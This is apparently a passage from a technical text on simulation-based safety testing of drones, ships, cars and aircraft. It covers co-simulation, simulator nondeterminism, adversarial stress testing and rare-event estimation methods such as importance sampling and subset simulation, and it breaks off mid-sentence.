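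A delay can also change the order of events. Suppose two drones need the same landing pad, and the pad's controller admits the one whose request arrives first. Drone A sends its request at 12 milliseconds and drone B at 18, but the simulators exchange values only every 20 milliseconds. B's request goes straight to the controller and arrives at 20 milliseconds. A's request first goes through a separate radio simulator, so it needs two exchanges and arrives at 40. The controller admits B, and A has to go around, perhaps with a low battery. The real controller would admit A if the real radio took less than 6 milliseconds longer to deliver A's request than B's.

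Shorter macro steps reduce both errors but increase computing time. Engineers can also put closely linked parts, such as a leg and the ground under it, in the same simulator, so that the simulators exchange only slowly changing values.

The Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI), maintained by the Modelica Association, is a standard for making such connections. A supplier packages a model as a Functional Mock-up Unit (FMU), an archive that holds the model's code and a description of the model. The code can be in compiled form, so a shipbuilder can run an engine maker's model without seeing its source code.

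FMI makes models compatible but does not ensure their accuracy, and the user still has to choose the macro step. The standard also lets the supplier decide whether a unit can return to an earlier state. If it can't, the orchestrator cannot go back to locate an event that happened between two communication points. Version 3.0, released in 2022, lets a unit stop before the end of a macro step when an event occurs.

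### A collision test at sea

Sitorus and colleagues used co-simulation to test a ship's collision-avoidance system. They built the ship from separate FMUs for the hull, engine, rudder, autopilot, speed control and collision avoidance, with two more for wind and current. The ship followed hand-written rules, and the team used a reinforcement-learning policy to test it. The policy steered two other ships nearby and was rewarded for causing a collision. To keep the traffic plausible, the team let each of these ships change course at most five times, by no more than 30 degrees each time.

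The tester could observe positions, speeds and some commands, but not the full internal state of the FMUs. The team therefore compared recurrent PPO, a training algorithm with a memory of earlier observations, with two algorithms that had no such memory. They trained each version five times and scored it on 100 traffic situations.

| Tester | Collisions caused, mean | Range over five trainings |
|---|---|---|
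| Recurrent PPO (with memory) | 66.8% | 64–69% |
| PPO | 65.2% | 58–71% |
| Soft actor-critic | 51.8% | 43–57% |

The memory made little difference to the average score. The gap of 1.6 percentage points is much smaller than the spread between training runs of ordinary PPO. Ordinary PPO also beat the recurrent version in three of the five pairs of runs, though scores varied less with memory.

These figures are not failure probabilities, because real ships do not try to collide. They are also weak evidence that the tester would find an unknown fault, because the avoidance system had a known weakness (it reacts to only one ship at a time) and the team scored the testers on the same 100 situations they had trained on. The team did not compare the testers with ships that changed course at random, so it is unclear how many of the collisions needed a trained tester.

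The FMUs made it easy to replace one part. The team swapped the avoidance system, which turned the ship to starboard, for a version that turned to port. The share of situations in which the tester caused a collision fell from 68% to 19%. After more training against both versions, the tester caused collisions in 55% of situations with either one. Most of the drop therefore came from the tester having learned to exploit starboard turns, and the 19% figure made the new system look much safer than it was. The same error could affect any comparison of two software versions that uses a tester trained against only one of them.

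The paper does not state the macro step. It may not matter much for a ship at 6 knots, which moves only 3 metres during even a one-second delay. It may matter more for the landing drone, which goes through 50 control cycles in that time.

### Adding physical parts

Engineers can replace parts of a simulation with the real thing, usually in stages.

| Set-up | What is real | Errors it can remove | Cost |
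|---|---|---|---|
| Software in the loop | The controller's code | Differences between the design of the controller and its actual code | Small; many runs in parallel, often faster than real time |
| Hardware in the loop | Also the onboard computer, sometimes sensors or motors | Wrong assumptions about computing time, message delays and rounding | Real time only; one run per rig; timing varies slightly |
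| Vehicle in the loop | The whole vehicle, on a test stand or an empty track | Wrong models of brakes, steering, motors and power supply | Real time plus resetting; wear and temperature change between runs |

The loss of speed is severe when failures are rare. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one landing in a million fails, engineers need about three million landings without a failure. If each landing takes 30 seconds, a single hardware rig would need almost three years. A hundred processors that each simulate the drone at 100 times real speed would need two and a half hours.

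Software-only simulation isn't always fast, though. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) tested a motorway driving system in BeamNG.tech, a simulator with detailed vehicle physics and realistic graphics. Each test took 320 seconds on average, including overhead. Three million of them would take one computer 30 years. The same tests took 80 seconds each in a simple two-dimensional simulator.

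Every set-up keeps the errors of the parts that are still simulated. A rig that feeds artificial images to a car's real computer can reveal that the computer responds too late, but not that low sun blinds the real camera. A car on rollers uses its real brakes, but its tyres do not touch a wet road. They can on an empty track, where engineers add virtual traffic to the car's sensor data, but somebody still has to decide how the virtual drivers behave.

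Joining physical and simulated parts can also introduce error. Suppose engineers clamp a real drone leg in a press and simulate the rest of the drone. The computer calculates how far the leg should compress, the press compresses it by that amount, and a sensor returns the force. If the press lags by 1 millisecond and the leg has a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, the simulated drone rebounds about 17% too fast, just as it did with the late message between two simulators. Engineers can compensate by sending the press a prediction of the position a millisecond ahead, but this brings back some of the modelling error that using a real leg was meant to remove.

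### The same test, a different verdict

A software simulator should at least give the same result when it runs the same scenario twice. Engineers add some randomness deliberately, such as sensor noise or unpredictable drivers, and can reproduce it by storing the seed, the number that starts the random sequence. *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin) studies unintended variation.

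Researchers ran 220 short routes in CARLA, a driving simulator. Each route was about 150 metres long and contained one hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars. On 43.6% of the routes, the verdict changed when they repeated the test with the same driving system. Engineers call such tests flaky. The verdicts covered eleven requirements. Some were minor, such as not driving much slower than the traffic, but the ban on hitting other vehicles was among the most affected.

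In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky. The MetaDrive tests used a small driving network trained by reinforcement learning, while the CARLA tests used a large one with camera and laser input. The scenarios also differed, so the gap is not due to the simulators alone.

One likely cause is CARLA's game engine, which spreads its calculations over several processor cores that may finish in a different order each time. Computers round every sum, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Game engines often keep only about seven digits, so for a car 100 metres from the map's origin, the rounding error is around a hundredth of a millimetre. If the closed loop amplifies errors by 5% per step, as in the earlier example with L = 1.05, this error grows to a centimetre in 7 seconds at CARLA's default of 20 steps per second, and to a metre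 in 12. A single guard can produce a difference that large much sooner. Osikowicz and colleagues found considerable variation within the first ten seconds.

*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) identified collisions and a heavily loaded computer as major contributors to the variation in CARLA. Both are a problem for safety testing, because the tests are meant to find collisions and large test campaigns load computers heavily. *SensoDat* (2024) reports similar problems with drones, which behaved differently from one simulated run to the next and between simulation and reality.

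### Two simulators, two verdicts

Changing the simulator can also change the test result. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), the same lane-keeping system drove the same road in three simulators. It failed in Donkey and BeamNG but not in Udacity. Possible causes include simulator bugs and poor synchronisation with the test software, but testers usually cannot investigate these causes.

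Sorokin and colleagues measured how often this happens by running 592 scenarios once in a simple simulator and once in a detailed one. The simple simulators gave the driving software the exact positions of obstacles and used basic equations of motion. The verdicts from the two simulators agreed in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini, a driving system also used on a research car, and in 62.3% for FrenetiX, the motorway system.

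Almost all of the scenarios on which the simulators agreed were passes. Both reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios, and of the scenarios that failed in at least one simulator, fewer than one in ten failed in both. It is less clear which kind of disagreement was more common. Sorokin and colleagues write that the simple simulators mostly missed failures that the detailed ones found, but the precision and recall figures in the same paper imply that false alarms were more common.

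Some of the disagreement may have been noise. The detailed simulator for Autoware Mini was CARLA. The team ran each scenario only once, so they could not distinguish differences between simulators from variation between CARLA runs. They also set CARLA's time step to 0.15 seconds, in which a car at 10 metres per second travels 1.5 metres. One test counted a failure if the moving car came within 1 metre of a pedestrian. If the software measures the distance only once per step, it can miss such a failure, and a small shift in timing can change the result.

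To save time, the team trained a classifier to predict from a scenario's settings whether the two simulators would agree, and ran the detailed one only when the classifier predicted that they might not. This method found 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone in the same time, with 31% fewer detailed runs. But when the team used the detailed simulator to repeat a sample of tests that had passed in the simple one, 20% failed for Autoware Mini's emergency braking and 16% for FrenetiX. Missing that many failures may be acceptable in a search for faults, but it would be far too many in an estimate of how often the system fails.

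### The effect on a failure estimate

A failure estimate can still be unbiased when tests are flaky. Suppose a scenario x fails in a fraction q(x) of repeated runs. If engineers draw scenarios from the operational profile and run each one once, the expected fraction of failures is the average of q over the profile. This average is the failure probability of the simulated system, including its accidental randomness.

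Whether the estimate should include that randomness depends on its source. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes a lift controller that uses a randomised search to assign lifts to passengers. Its results vary even in a deterministic simulator and would also vary in a real building, so the estimate should include this variation. It should exclude variation caused by the order in which a computer's cores finish their work, because that would not occur on a real road.

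Reruns are a common source of bias in failure estimates. Suppose 10% of scenarios fail half the time and the rest never fail, so the failure probability is 5%. A team that repeats every failed test, and dismisses the failure if the second run passes, will report 2.5% on average. If it instead runs each scenario many times and discards those with mixed results, it will report zero. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure, and excludes them from its dataset. This is reasonable for training a program that selects tests, but in a failure estimate it would remove many of the scenarios closest to the boundary between safe and unsafe.

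Repeated runs of the same scenarios also provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs. If a team runs 100 scenarios 100 times each and 10 fail every time while the rest never fail, the estimated failure probability is 10%. Treating the 10,000 runs as independent gives a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, but the correct figure is 3 points because the team sampled only 100 sets of conditions.

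More runs do nothing to reduce a systematic difference between simulators. For simulators A and B,

P(fail in A) − P(fail in B) = P(fail only in A) − P(fail only in B).

The two terms on the right can cancel, so two simulators could both give a failure probability of 5% even if no scenario fails in both. An engineer who compared only these probabilities would think the simulators' results confirmed each other.

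The equation also limits how much evidence a fast simulator can provide. Suppose it completes three million runs without a failure, which puts the probability of failure in that simulator below one in a million at 95% confidence. To make a claim about the detailed simulator, the team also needs to know how often a scenario fails in the detailed simulator but not in the fast one. If they can complete 3,000 paired runs and find no such case, they can put that rate below one in a thousand, so their bound on the failure probability in the detailed simulator is also about one in a thousand. The same problem arises when the comparison is with a real vehicle, where far fewer paired runs are possible.

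Making a simulator deterministic removes the flakiness, but it can hide how fragile a result is. In the parapet example, a deterministic simulator would produce a safe landing every time from one starting position and a crash every time from another 2 millimetres away. Engineers learn more by varying the starting position within the uncertainty of the real drone's position. The spread of results then reflects the drone's surroundings instead of the load on the computer. If engineers also store the seed of each run, they can replay any failure exactly.

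## Finding failures and estimating their frequency from simulator runs

Engineers use simulators to find conditions in which a policy fails and to estimate how often it will fail in use. They can look for failures by concentrating on the most dangerous conditions, but they also have to account for how likely each condition is when they estimate the failure rate.

### Measuring how close a rollout came to failure

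A robustness score measures how narrowly a rollout avoided failure, which a verdict of "safe" does not show. The score is negative if the rollout violates the requirement. Zhang and colleagues used this kind of safety margin in their tolerance tests. For the landing drone, the score can be the limit of 2 metres per second minus the highest impact speed, so a touchdown at 1.4 scores 0.6 and one at 2.5 scores −0.5.

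For a requirement with several parts, the score is the smallest margin if every part must hold, and the largest if any one part is enough. Similarly, if a condition must always hold, its score is the smallest margin during the rollout, and if it must hold only at some point, its score is the largest. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026), a simulated quadrotor must stay above 0.92 metres after the first second and never rise above 1.5 metres. If its lowest height after the first second is 0.95 metres and its highest at any time is 1.42 metres, the margins are 0.03 and 0.08, so the score is 0.03.

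Margins in different units need a common scale. Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, simulate a diving F-16 that must not hit the ground or stall. They divide its altitude by the starting altitude, 950 feet, and the gap between its angle of attack and the stall angle by the stall angle, 25 degrees. A flight that descends to 95 feet and reaches an angle of attack of 20 degrees has margins of 0.1 and 0.2, and its score is the smaller of the two, 0.1. If they had divided the altitude by 95 feet instead, the margins would be 1 and 0.2, and a search for low scores would favour stalls over ground collisions.

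### Searching for the lowest score

With a robustness score, falsification becomes a minimisation problem. Let x stand for everything that varies between rollouts, such as the starting position, the gusts and the sensor errors, and let S(x) be the score. The search looks for any x with S(x) < 0:

1. Choose several values of x, simulate each one and compute its score.
2. Use these scores to choose the next values of x, mostly near the lowest scores so far.
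3. Stop when a score is negative or the budget of runs is used up.

Methods differ mainly in the second step, choosing what to simulate next. An evolutionary algorithm makes random changes to the lowest-scoring rollouts. Bayesian optimisation fits a Gaussian process to the scores and tries values of x where the predicted score is low or very uncertain. Once a search has found one low-scoring area, it spends most of its remaining runs there, so falsification tends to miss failures elsewhere.

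### Adaptive stress testing

The failure that a search finds may be so unlikely that it hardly matters, such as a crash in a gust stronger than any on record. Adaptive stress testing looks for likely failures. It uses reinforcement learning to train a second policy, the tester, which chooses the disturbance at each step while the controller under test responds. The tester's reward has two parts:

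- At every step, it receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability (or probability density) under the operational profile.
- If the rollout ends without a failure, it receives a large penalty, which grows with the remaining margin.

Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failing rollout with the highest total reward is the most likely failure. Suppose the landing drone's gusts are independent and normally distributed, and two sequences of ten gusts both cause a crash. The first has one gust of 5 standard deviations and nine of zero, while the second has ten gusts of 1.2 standard deviations in the same direction. Up to a shared constant, the log probability is −5²/2 = −12.5 for the first and −10 × 1.2²/2 = −7.2 for the second. The steady wind is therefore about 200 times as likely as the single strong gust, and the tester receives more reward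 for finding it.

The survey by Corso and colleagues describes the method's use on ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The tester controlled random elements of simulated encounters, such as the pilots' manoeuvres, and searched for near mid-air collisions. Researchers also ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, through the same encounters to find cases where only the new system failed. This comparison is useful because some encounters are so difficult that any system would fail.

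The tester doesn't need equations for the aircraft, but it must be able to set the disturbances, and someone must specify how likely they are. Researchers have trained similar testers to control the traffic around a car, and test generators for drones often vary the obstacles instead. The failure probability is the total likelihood of all failing rollouts, not the likelihood of the one that a tester finds.

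### Failure-based testing of trained policies

When a policy rarely fails, its failures are hard to find using only the reward it was trained on. In the cart-pole task, for example, every successful run earns exactly 500 points, so the reward does not distinguish an easy success from a narrow one. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) uses knowledge of the task instead. A person specifies which starting conditions look hardest, and the method tries those first while keeping the tests spread out.

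To spread out the tests, the method picks the value of each variable that is furthest from those already tested. If earlier tests used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 on a range from 0 to 1, it picks 1 next and then 0.5. This rule favours the ends of the range, which suits tasks where extreme starts are the hardest. In Mountain Car, a start near the bottom of the valley with no speed seems hardest, so the team remapped the values to favour the middle of the range.

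The team trained one policy for each of four simulated tasks and kept only policies that failed fewer than 500 times in 100,000 random tests. It then counted how many tests each search method needed to find a first failure, averaged over 20 repetitions. The table includes MDPFuzz, which randomly changes earlier tests and is guided mainly by the reward.

| Task | Inputs varied | Failures in 100,000 random tests | Random testing | MDPFuzz | Failure-based testing |
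|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 4 | 226 | 492 | 2,341 | 63 |
| Lunar lander | 2 | 164 | 533 | 616 | 70 |
| Mountain Car | 2 | 56 | 2,177 | 96 | 444 |
| Walking humanoid | 47 | 112 | 1,261 | 1,268 | 525 |

Failure-based testing needed 58% to 87% fewer tests than random testing to find a failure. The smallest reduction, 58% for the humanoid, is probably an overestimate. The humanoid policy failed in 112 of 100,000 random tests, so random testing should take about 893 tests on average to find a failure. The average of 1,261 over 20 repetitions was therefore somewhat high by chance. Compared with 893, the reduction is 41%. For the humanoid, the method's advantage over two of the other search methods was also not statistically significant.

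MDPFuzz did worse than random testing on the cart-pole, where the reward gives no guidance, but very well in Mountain Car, where low rewards surround the failures. However, its count of 96 runs there excludes 2,000 preparatory runs. At Mountain Car's failure rate, 2,000 random runs have a 67% chance of including a failure. The human guess was slightly wrong for this task. The team directed its tests towards a starting position of −0.5, but the failures clustered around −0.3. The method using that guess still found them because it spreads its tests.

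### Why an unsuccessful search gives no failure rate

Another method in the same study, G-Model, trains a generative network to propose tests. In Mountain Car, 19 of its 20 searches each ran 100,000 tests without finding a failure, whereas random testing of the same policy had found 56 failures in the same number of tests. From those 19 searches alone, an engineer could not have distinguished this policy from one that never fails. The network had trouble converging in training and proposed tests outside the permitted range. The team moved these tests to the edge of the range, but the failures were near the middle.

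A search that finds many failures still doesn't give a failure rate, because the share of tests that fail depends on where the method searches. One method found many cart-pole failures by making small changes to tests that had already failed, but it missed a separate group of failures at one end of the track. To estimate a failure probability, engineers need to know how likely their procedure was to choose each test and how likely the same conditions are in use.

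### Plain Monte Carlo

Plain Monte Carlo is the simple count of failures in rollouts drawn from the operational profile. Each rollout counts as 1 with probability p and as 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p). The average of n independent rollouts has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives the relative standard error:

√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np) when p is small.

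Here np is the expected number of failures, so a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures, however rare they are. If p is one in a million, getting that many takes about 100 million runs. Simulating 100 million landings would take three and a half days on the hundred processors in the earlier example, and 95 years on the single hardware rig. Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026) give the same rule in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*: a probability of 10⁻ʳ needs about 10ʳ⁺² runs.

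An upper bound takes fewer runs than an estimate. If the failure probability is p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. If p were any larger, a record without failures would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. This is the source of the earlier figure of three million landings for a rate below one in a million. With one failure the bound is about 4.7/n, so the same claim would take 4.7 million landings.

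The rule applies only to independent draws from the operational profile. For G-Model's 100,000 tests without a failure, it would give an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 in 100,000, but the policy failed 56 times in 100,000 random tests.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulation and corrects for this in the result. Let p(x) now be the probability density of conditions x in the operational profile, and let q(x) be another density, called the proposal. Engineers draw n sets of conditions from q and compute

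P(fail) ≈ (1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the runs that failed.

The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the run's weight. If a gust is 1,000 times as common in the simulation as in reality, a failure it causes counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal assigns nonzero probability to every condition that can cause a failure.

Suppose sideways gusts follow a normal distribution, and the landing drone hits the parapet if a gust to the right exceeds 4.75 standard deviations. This happens about once in a million landings. An engineer shifts the centre of the distribution from 0 to 4.75 and leaves its width unchanged. About half the simulated landings now end in a crash. For a gust of x standard deviations, the weight is

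exp(4.75²/2 − 4.75x),

which is about 13 millionths for a gust just strong enough to cause a crash, and less for stronger gusts. With this proposal, a relative standard error of 10% takes about 540 runs instead of 100 million.

In theory, an even better proposal q would contain only failing conditions, in the same proportions as in the operational profile. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) shows that every weight would then equal the failure probability, so a single run would give the exact answer. Constructing this proposal would require already knowing the failure probability, so practical methods try to approximate the proposal instead.

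Importance sampling requires a formula for the operational profile, p(x), because every weight includes it, but equations for the drone are unnecessary. If a simulator generates traffic or weather internally, engineers must be able to control those random choices and calculate how likely they are.

### The cross-entropy method

In the gust example, the engineer knew where to centre the proposal. The cross-entropy method finds a suitable centre by repeated simulation. It starts with a family of distributions, such as normal distributions with any mean and width, and works as follows:

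1. Set the proposal equal to the operational profile.
2. Draw a batch of conditions from the proposal, simulate them and compute the robustness scores.
3. Select the lowest-scoring runs, for example the lowest 20%.
4. Fit a new proposal to these runs, giving each its weight p(x)/q(x).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until at least 20% of a batch fails.
6. Fit the proposal once more, to the failing runs only, then draw a final batch and compute the weighted failure rate.

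The gust example shows how the method can move towards failures before any have occurred in the simulator. The lowest-scoring 20% of the first batch are landings with gusts above 0.84 standard deviations. Their average gust is 1.4, so the second proposal is centred there. If the proposal's width is held fixed, later batches move the centre to about 2.6, 3.7 and then 4.7, and almost half the landings fail at that last setting. With 1,000 runs per batch, this takes 4,000 runs, whereas only one in a million ordinary landings ends in a crash.

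### Subset simulation

Subset simulation does not need a family of proposals. It writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. If one landing in ten scores below some threshold, and one in ten of those scores below a lower threshold, then one in a hundred scores below the lower one. For a failure probability of one in a million, six such factors are enough:

1. Simulate a batch of conditions drawn from the operational profile.
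2. Set a threshold so that 10% of the runs score below it.
3. Take one of these runs, change its conditions slightly and simulate it again. If the new score is still below the threshold, accept the new run with a probability that depends on how likely its conditions are in the operational profile. If the new run fails either test, count the old run again.
4. Repeat step 3 until there is a full batch of runs below the threshold.
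5. Return to step 2 with the new batch, and continue until the threshold reaches zero.
6. Multiply the fractions from all the levels.

The third step is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. It keeps the runs that score below the threshold in the same proportions as they would have in use. If all runs were independent, six levels of 5,400 runs each, or about 32,000 in total, would give a relative standard error of 10%. Reaching that error actually takes more runs because each run resembles the one it came from.

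The fraction of 10% is a compromise, because widely spaced thresholds need more runs per level and closely spaced ones need more levels. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025) explains this trade-off and cites a recommended range of 10% to 30%.

### Separate failure regions

Changes of mode can divide the dangerous conditions into separate regions. Suppose a strong gust to the right pushes the landing drone onto the parapet in Descend mode. A strong gust to the left makes the policy abort the landing, and the drone hits an overhanging aerial in Go-around mode. Weaker gusts in either direction are harmless, so a wide safe range separates the two kinds of crash. A search that starts from one kind and makes small changes to the gust will not find the other.

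Suppose there are two kinds of crash, and each requires a gust of more than 4.75 standard deviations. Each has a probability of one in a million, so the true failure rate is two in a million. An engineer who knows only about the parapet centres the importance-sampling proposal on a gust of 4.75 standard deviations to the right. After 54,000 runs, the estimate is close to one in a million, half the true rate, with an apparent standard error of 1%. Further runs would reduce the apparent error without correcting the estimate.

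In theory, this estimate is still correct on average, because a normal distribution gives some probability to every gust. But a crash on the left requires a gust 9.5 standard deviations from the proposal's centre, which occurs about once in 10²¹ runs. Such a run would have a weight of about 5 × 10¹⁴ and would completely change the estimate. The apparent error is small because such runs almost never occur.

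Subset simulation can also miss a failure region. If moderate gusts to the right lower the score, but gusts to the left don't lower it until the drone aborts, almost all the runs below the first threshold will have gusts to the right. Every later batch is generated from those runs, so the method can miss the aborts caused by gusts to the left.

Trained policies also have scattered failures. Lin and colleagues tested nine further policies for the cart-pole, lunar lander and Mountain Car tasks, running up to 100,000 tests on each policy. They found clusters of failures near the starts they had identified as hardest, and isolated failures elsewhere. Those tasks have few physical modes, so the policy itself may create separate failure regions.

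Repeated estimates can agree closely and still be far from the true value. Helal and Elvira applied a version of subset simulation with a single proposal to a mathematical test function with many separate failure regions. Its estimates varied by only about 6%, but they averaged 82% when the true failure probability was 7.3%. On another function with four failure regions, a cross-entropy method with four proposals found only two of them. Helal and Elvira's own method found all four. It adapts several proposals and reassigns runs between them so that they do not all concentrate in one region.

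### Guarding against an unknown region

One precaution is to draw some runs from the original operational profile. If a tenth come from there, no weight can exceed 10, so one unexpected failure cannot dominate the estimate. Renganathan and Booth gradually reduce this share as the simulations proceed. On a two-dimensional test function, their first five runs missed three of the four failure regions, but the method had found all four by the 45th run. Those regions were much more likely to be hit than a one-in-a-million failure. In the drone example, only 5,400 of 54,000 runs would come from the operational profile, and the chance that any of them hits the aerial is about 0.5%.

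Limited weights also make a statistical guarantee possible. Dietrich and colleagues prove that, with confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is at most

Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1)).

Z is the weighted failure rate, V is the variance of the weighted results, and W is the largest possible weight. The bound holds even if the proposal misses a failure region. At 95% confidence, the last term is about 8.6W/n. Since W is at least 1, the bound can't be lower than about 8.6/n, almost three times the 3/n that plain Monte Carlo gives when no run fails. To show at this confidence level that the failure rate is below one in a million, engineers would need at least 8.6 million runs, however good the proposal is.

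The formula is more useful when failures are common enough to appear in the data, because a good proposal then makes V small. Dietrich and colleagues tested it on a cruise-control system whose starting states were considered safe under an optimistic assumption about braking. About 0.85% of those starts led to a collision. As the number of runs n grew, the gap between the bound and the true rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for plain Monte Carlo.

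The quadrotor has 12 state variables and failed in about 1.37% of runs. With a million runs and a one-in-a-million chance of error, importance sampling gave an upper bound of 1.38% on the failure rate, compared with 1.43% from plain Monte Carlo. The improvement was small partly because the learned failure region missed some failures, so the team drew only 15% of its runs from that region.

### When the score is flat until a jump

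The cross-entropy method and subset simulation both depend on the score falling gradually as conditions become more dangerous. At the parapet, the score drops abruptly from 1 for every landing that clears the edge to −2.4 for every landing that clips it.

Suppose all 1,000 runs in the first batch of subset simulation clear the parapet. They all score 1, so no threshold separates the most dangerous 10% from the rest. If the program accepts every run that scores 1 or less, it accepts the whole batch, so the next batch has the same distribution and the threshold never falls. The cross-entropy method has the same problem, because its "lowest-scoring 20%" is an arbitrary choice among equal scores.

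Small variations in the score can be worse than no variation. If a weak battery makes some landings slightly harder, the algorithm will select those landings and move towards weaker batteries. It may then produce a plausible estimate of the rate of hard landings without ever simulating a collision with the parapet.

A better score would be the smallest distance between a rotor tip and the parapet, which falls steadily to zero as the drone drifts towards the edge. For other jumps, engineers can use the distance to the relevant guard, such as how many more open readings the software needs before it aborts. Identifying that guard is difficult when the boundary lies inside a neural network.

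A score that guides the search only part of the way to failure still reduces the number of runs needed. If subset simulation gets through three levels before the score goes flat, those levels account for a factor of 1,000 in the failure probability. If that probability is one in a million, the remaining factor is one in 1,000, and plain Monte Carlo within the last subset needs about 100,000 independent runs to estimate it with a 10% error.

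### Recent results

The table gives three results from 2025. "Error" is the average error of the estimates, followed by how much they varied between repetitions. The last column shows what the plain Monte Carlo formula gives for the same number of runs.

| System | Random inputs | True failure probability | Runs | Error | Plain Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator (Kruse and colleagues) | 200 | 0.094% | 30,000 | 0.4% too high, ±3% | ±19% |
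| Linear test function (Helal and Elvira) | 80 | 0.023% | 105,000–135,000 | 8% too high, ±5% | ±18–20% |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance (Kruse and colleagues) | 202 | 0.061% | 69,000 | 49% too low, ±62% | ±15% |

For the oscillator, plain Monte Carlo would need more than 30 times as many runs to match the method's precision. The linear function tests the effect of many inputs, but it has a single failure region, so it does not test whether a method can find several. Subset simulation with a single proposal underestimated the probability by a factor of about 40 million.

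The F-16 is the only control system in this table, and on it the best method did worse than plain Monte Carlo would have with the same number of runs. The aircraft starts in a dive at 950 feet, and its hand-designed controller levels the wings and then pulls up. Drift in the roll and pitch sensors can make the aircraft hit the ground or stall.

Kruse and colleagues built their proposals from several normal distributions. In the standard version, each distribution can have a different width in every direction, which gives it far too many parameters to fit reliably from a few thousand runs. Their version adjusts only eight directions and uses one common width for the rest. For the F-16, the standard version produced only stalls and underestimated the failure rate by about 99.9%, while their version produced both stalls and ground collisions.

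A missed region probably doesn't fully explain the 99.9% error. On a 40-dimensional test function with four equally likely failure regions, the standard version with the cross-entropy method gave an estimate that was 99.7% too low. Finding only one of the four regions and estimating its probability correctly would have limited the error to 75%.

The weights become unreliable when there are many inputs. If the proposal is 20% too narrow in each of 200 dimensions, a typical weight is about 0.0002, although the average should be 1, because a few extremely rare runs account for most of the average. A batch of 10,000 runs will usually contain none of them, so the estimate is far too low. The variation between the observed weights is a poor check for this error, since it also depends on runs that are missing from the batch.

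When a simulator has only a few inputs, a model of the score can save far more runs. Renganathan and Booth fit a Gaussian process to the score and draw most new runs from where it predicts failures are likely. For a metal shaft with five random inputs, they estimated the failure probability (4.7 in a million) from fewer than 100 evaluations. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 21 million evaluations for a 10% error. The shaft's score comes from a short formula and changes continuously with the inputs. Renganathan and Booth warn that discontinuities may slow the method down, and that it does not naturally handle discrete inputs, such as which of a drone's motors fails.

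The F-16, the cruise control and the quadrotor are the only systems in these studies that have controllers, and all three controllers are conventional. The results therefore do not show how well the estimation methods work on a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues did test trained policies, but after selecting them with random tests, they measured how quickly a search finds a failure rather than how often the policies fail.

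Much of the difficulty with the F-16 comes from treating a whole flight as one point in 202 dimensions. The proposal must fix two starting angles and 200 sensor disturbances before the flight begins. A disturbance that is harmless in level flight may be critical near the ground, so a proposal could instead choose each disturbance based on the aircraft's current state. This would require estimating the risk of failure from each state.

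## Learning the risk of each state without a model

The risk of a state is the probability that a rollout will fail after reaching that state. The landing drone's risk might be one in a thousand at the start of a calm descent and one in ten when a strong gust hits it beside the parapet. The methods in the previous section give one failure probability for whole rollouts. The risk of each state also shows engineers where the danger arises, and software can use it in flight to decide when to switch to a backup controller.

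### A recursion for risk

Let R(x) be the risk of state x under a fixed policy. It follows these rules:

- If x violates the safety requirement, R(x) = 1.
- If the rollout has ended safely in x, R(x) = 0.
- Otherwise, R(x) = E[R(x′)], where x′ is the state at the next reading and E is the average over everything random in between.

The last rule relies on the Markov property, which means that the future depends only on the current state. If x leads half the time to a state with a risk of 0.2 and otherwise to one with no risk, the risk of x is 0.1. For the landing drone, x has to include the software's mode and its count of open switch readings, because both affect what happens next.

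The rules have a single solution only if every rollout eventually ends. If a drone could hover forever, each hovering state would lead to another, and the last rule would hold whether their shared risk was 0, 0.5 or 1. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (Fontanari, Crestaz et al., 2026) therefore assumes that the system always reaches either its goal or a failure. A time limit also guarantees a single solution if the state includes the time remaining.

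### Learning from observed transitions

Calculating E[R(x′)] directly requires the probability of every possible next state, which a black box does not provide. Temporal-difference learning uses the next state that actually occurred:

R(x) ← R(x) + α × (target − R(x)).

The target is 1 if x is a failure, 0 if the rollout has ended safely, and the current estimate R(x′) otherwise. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each observation moves the estimate. A single next state may be unusually good or bad, but over many visits these differences average out. The critic that helped train Imrie and colleagues' delivery vehicle learned similarly, but from rewards instead of failures.

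The method needs only a list of observed transitions and a test for whether a state is a failure or a safe ending. If there are few states, a table can store a risk estimate for each. A drone has far too many states for a table, so a neural network takes the state as input and outputs the estimated risk.

### A descent with a rare gust mode

Suppose 2% of the landing drone's descents enter a gust mode, in which the crash risk is 0.1. In the other 98%, the risk is 0.001. The risk at the start of a descent is then

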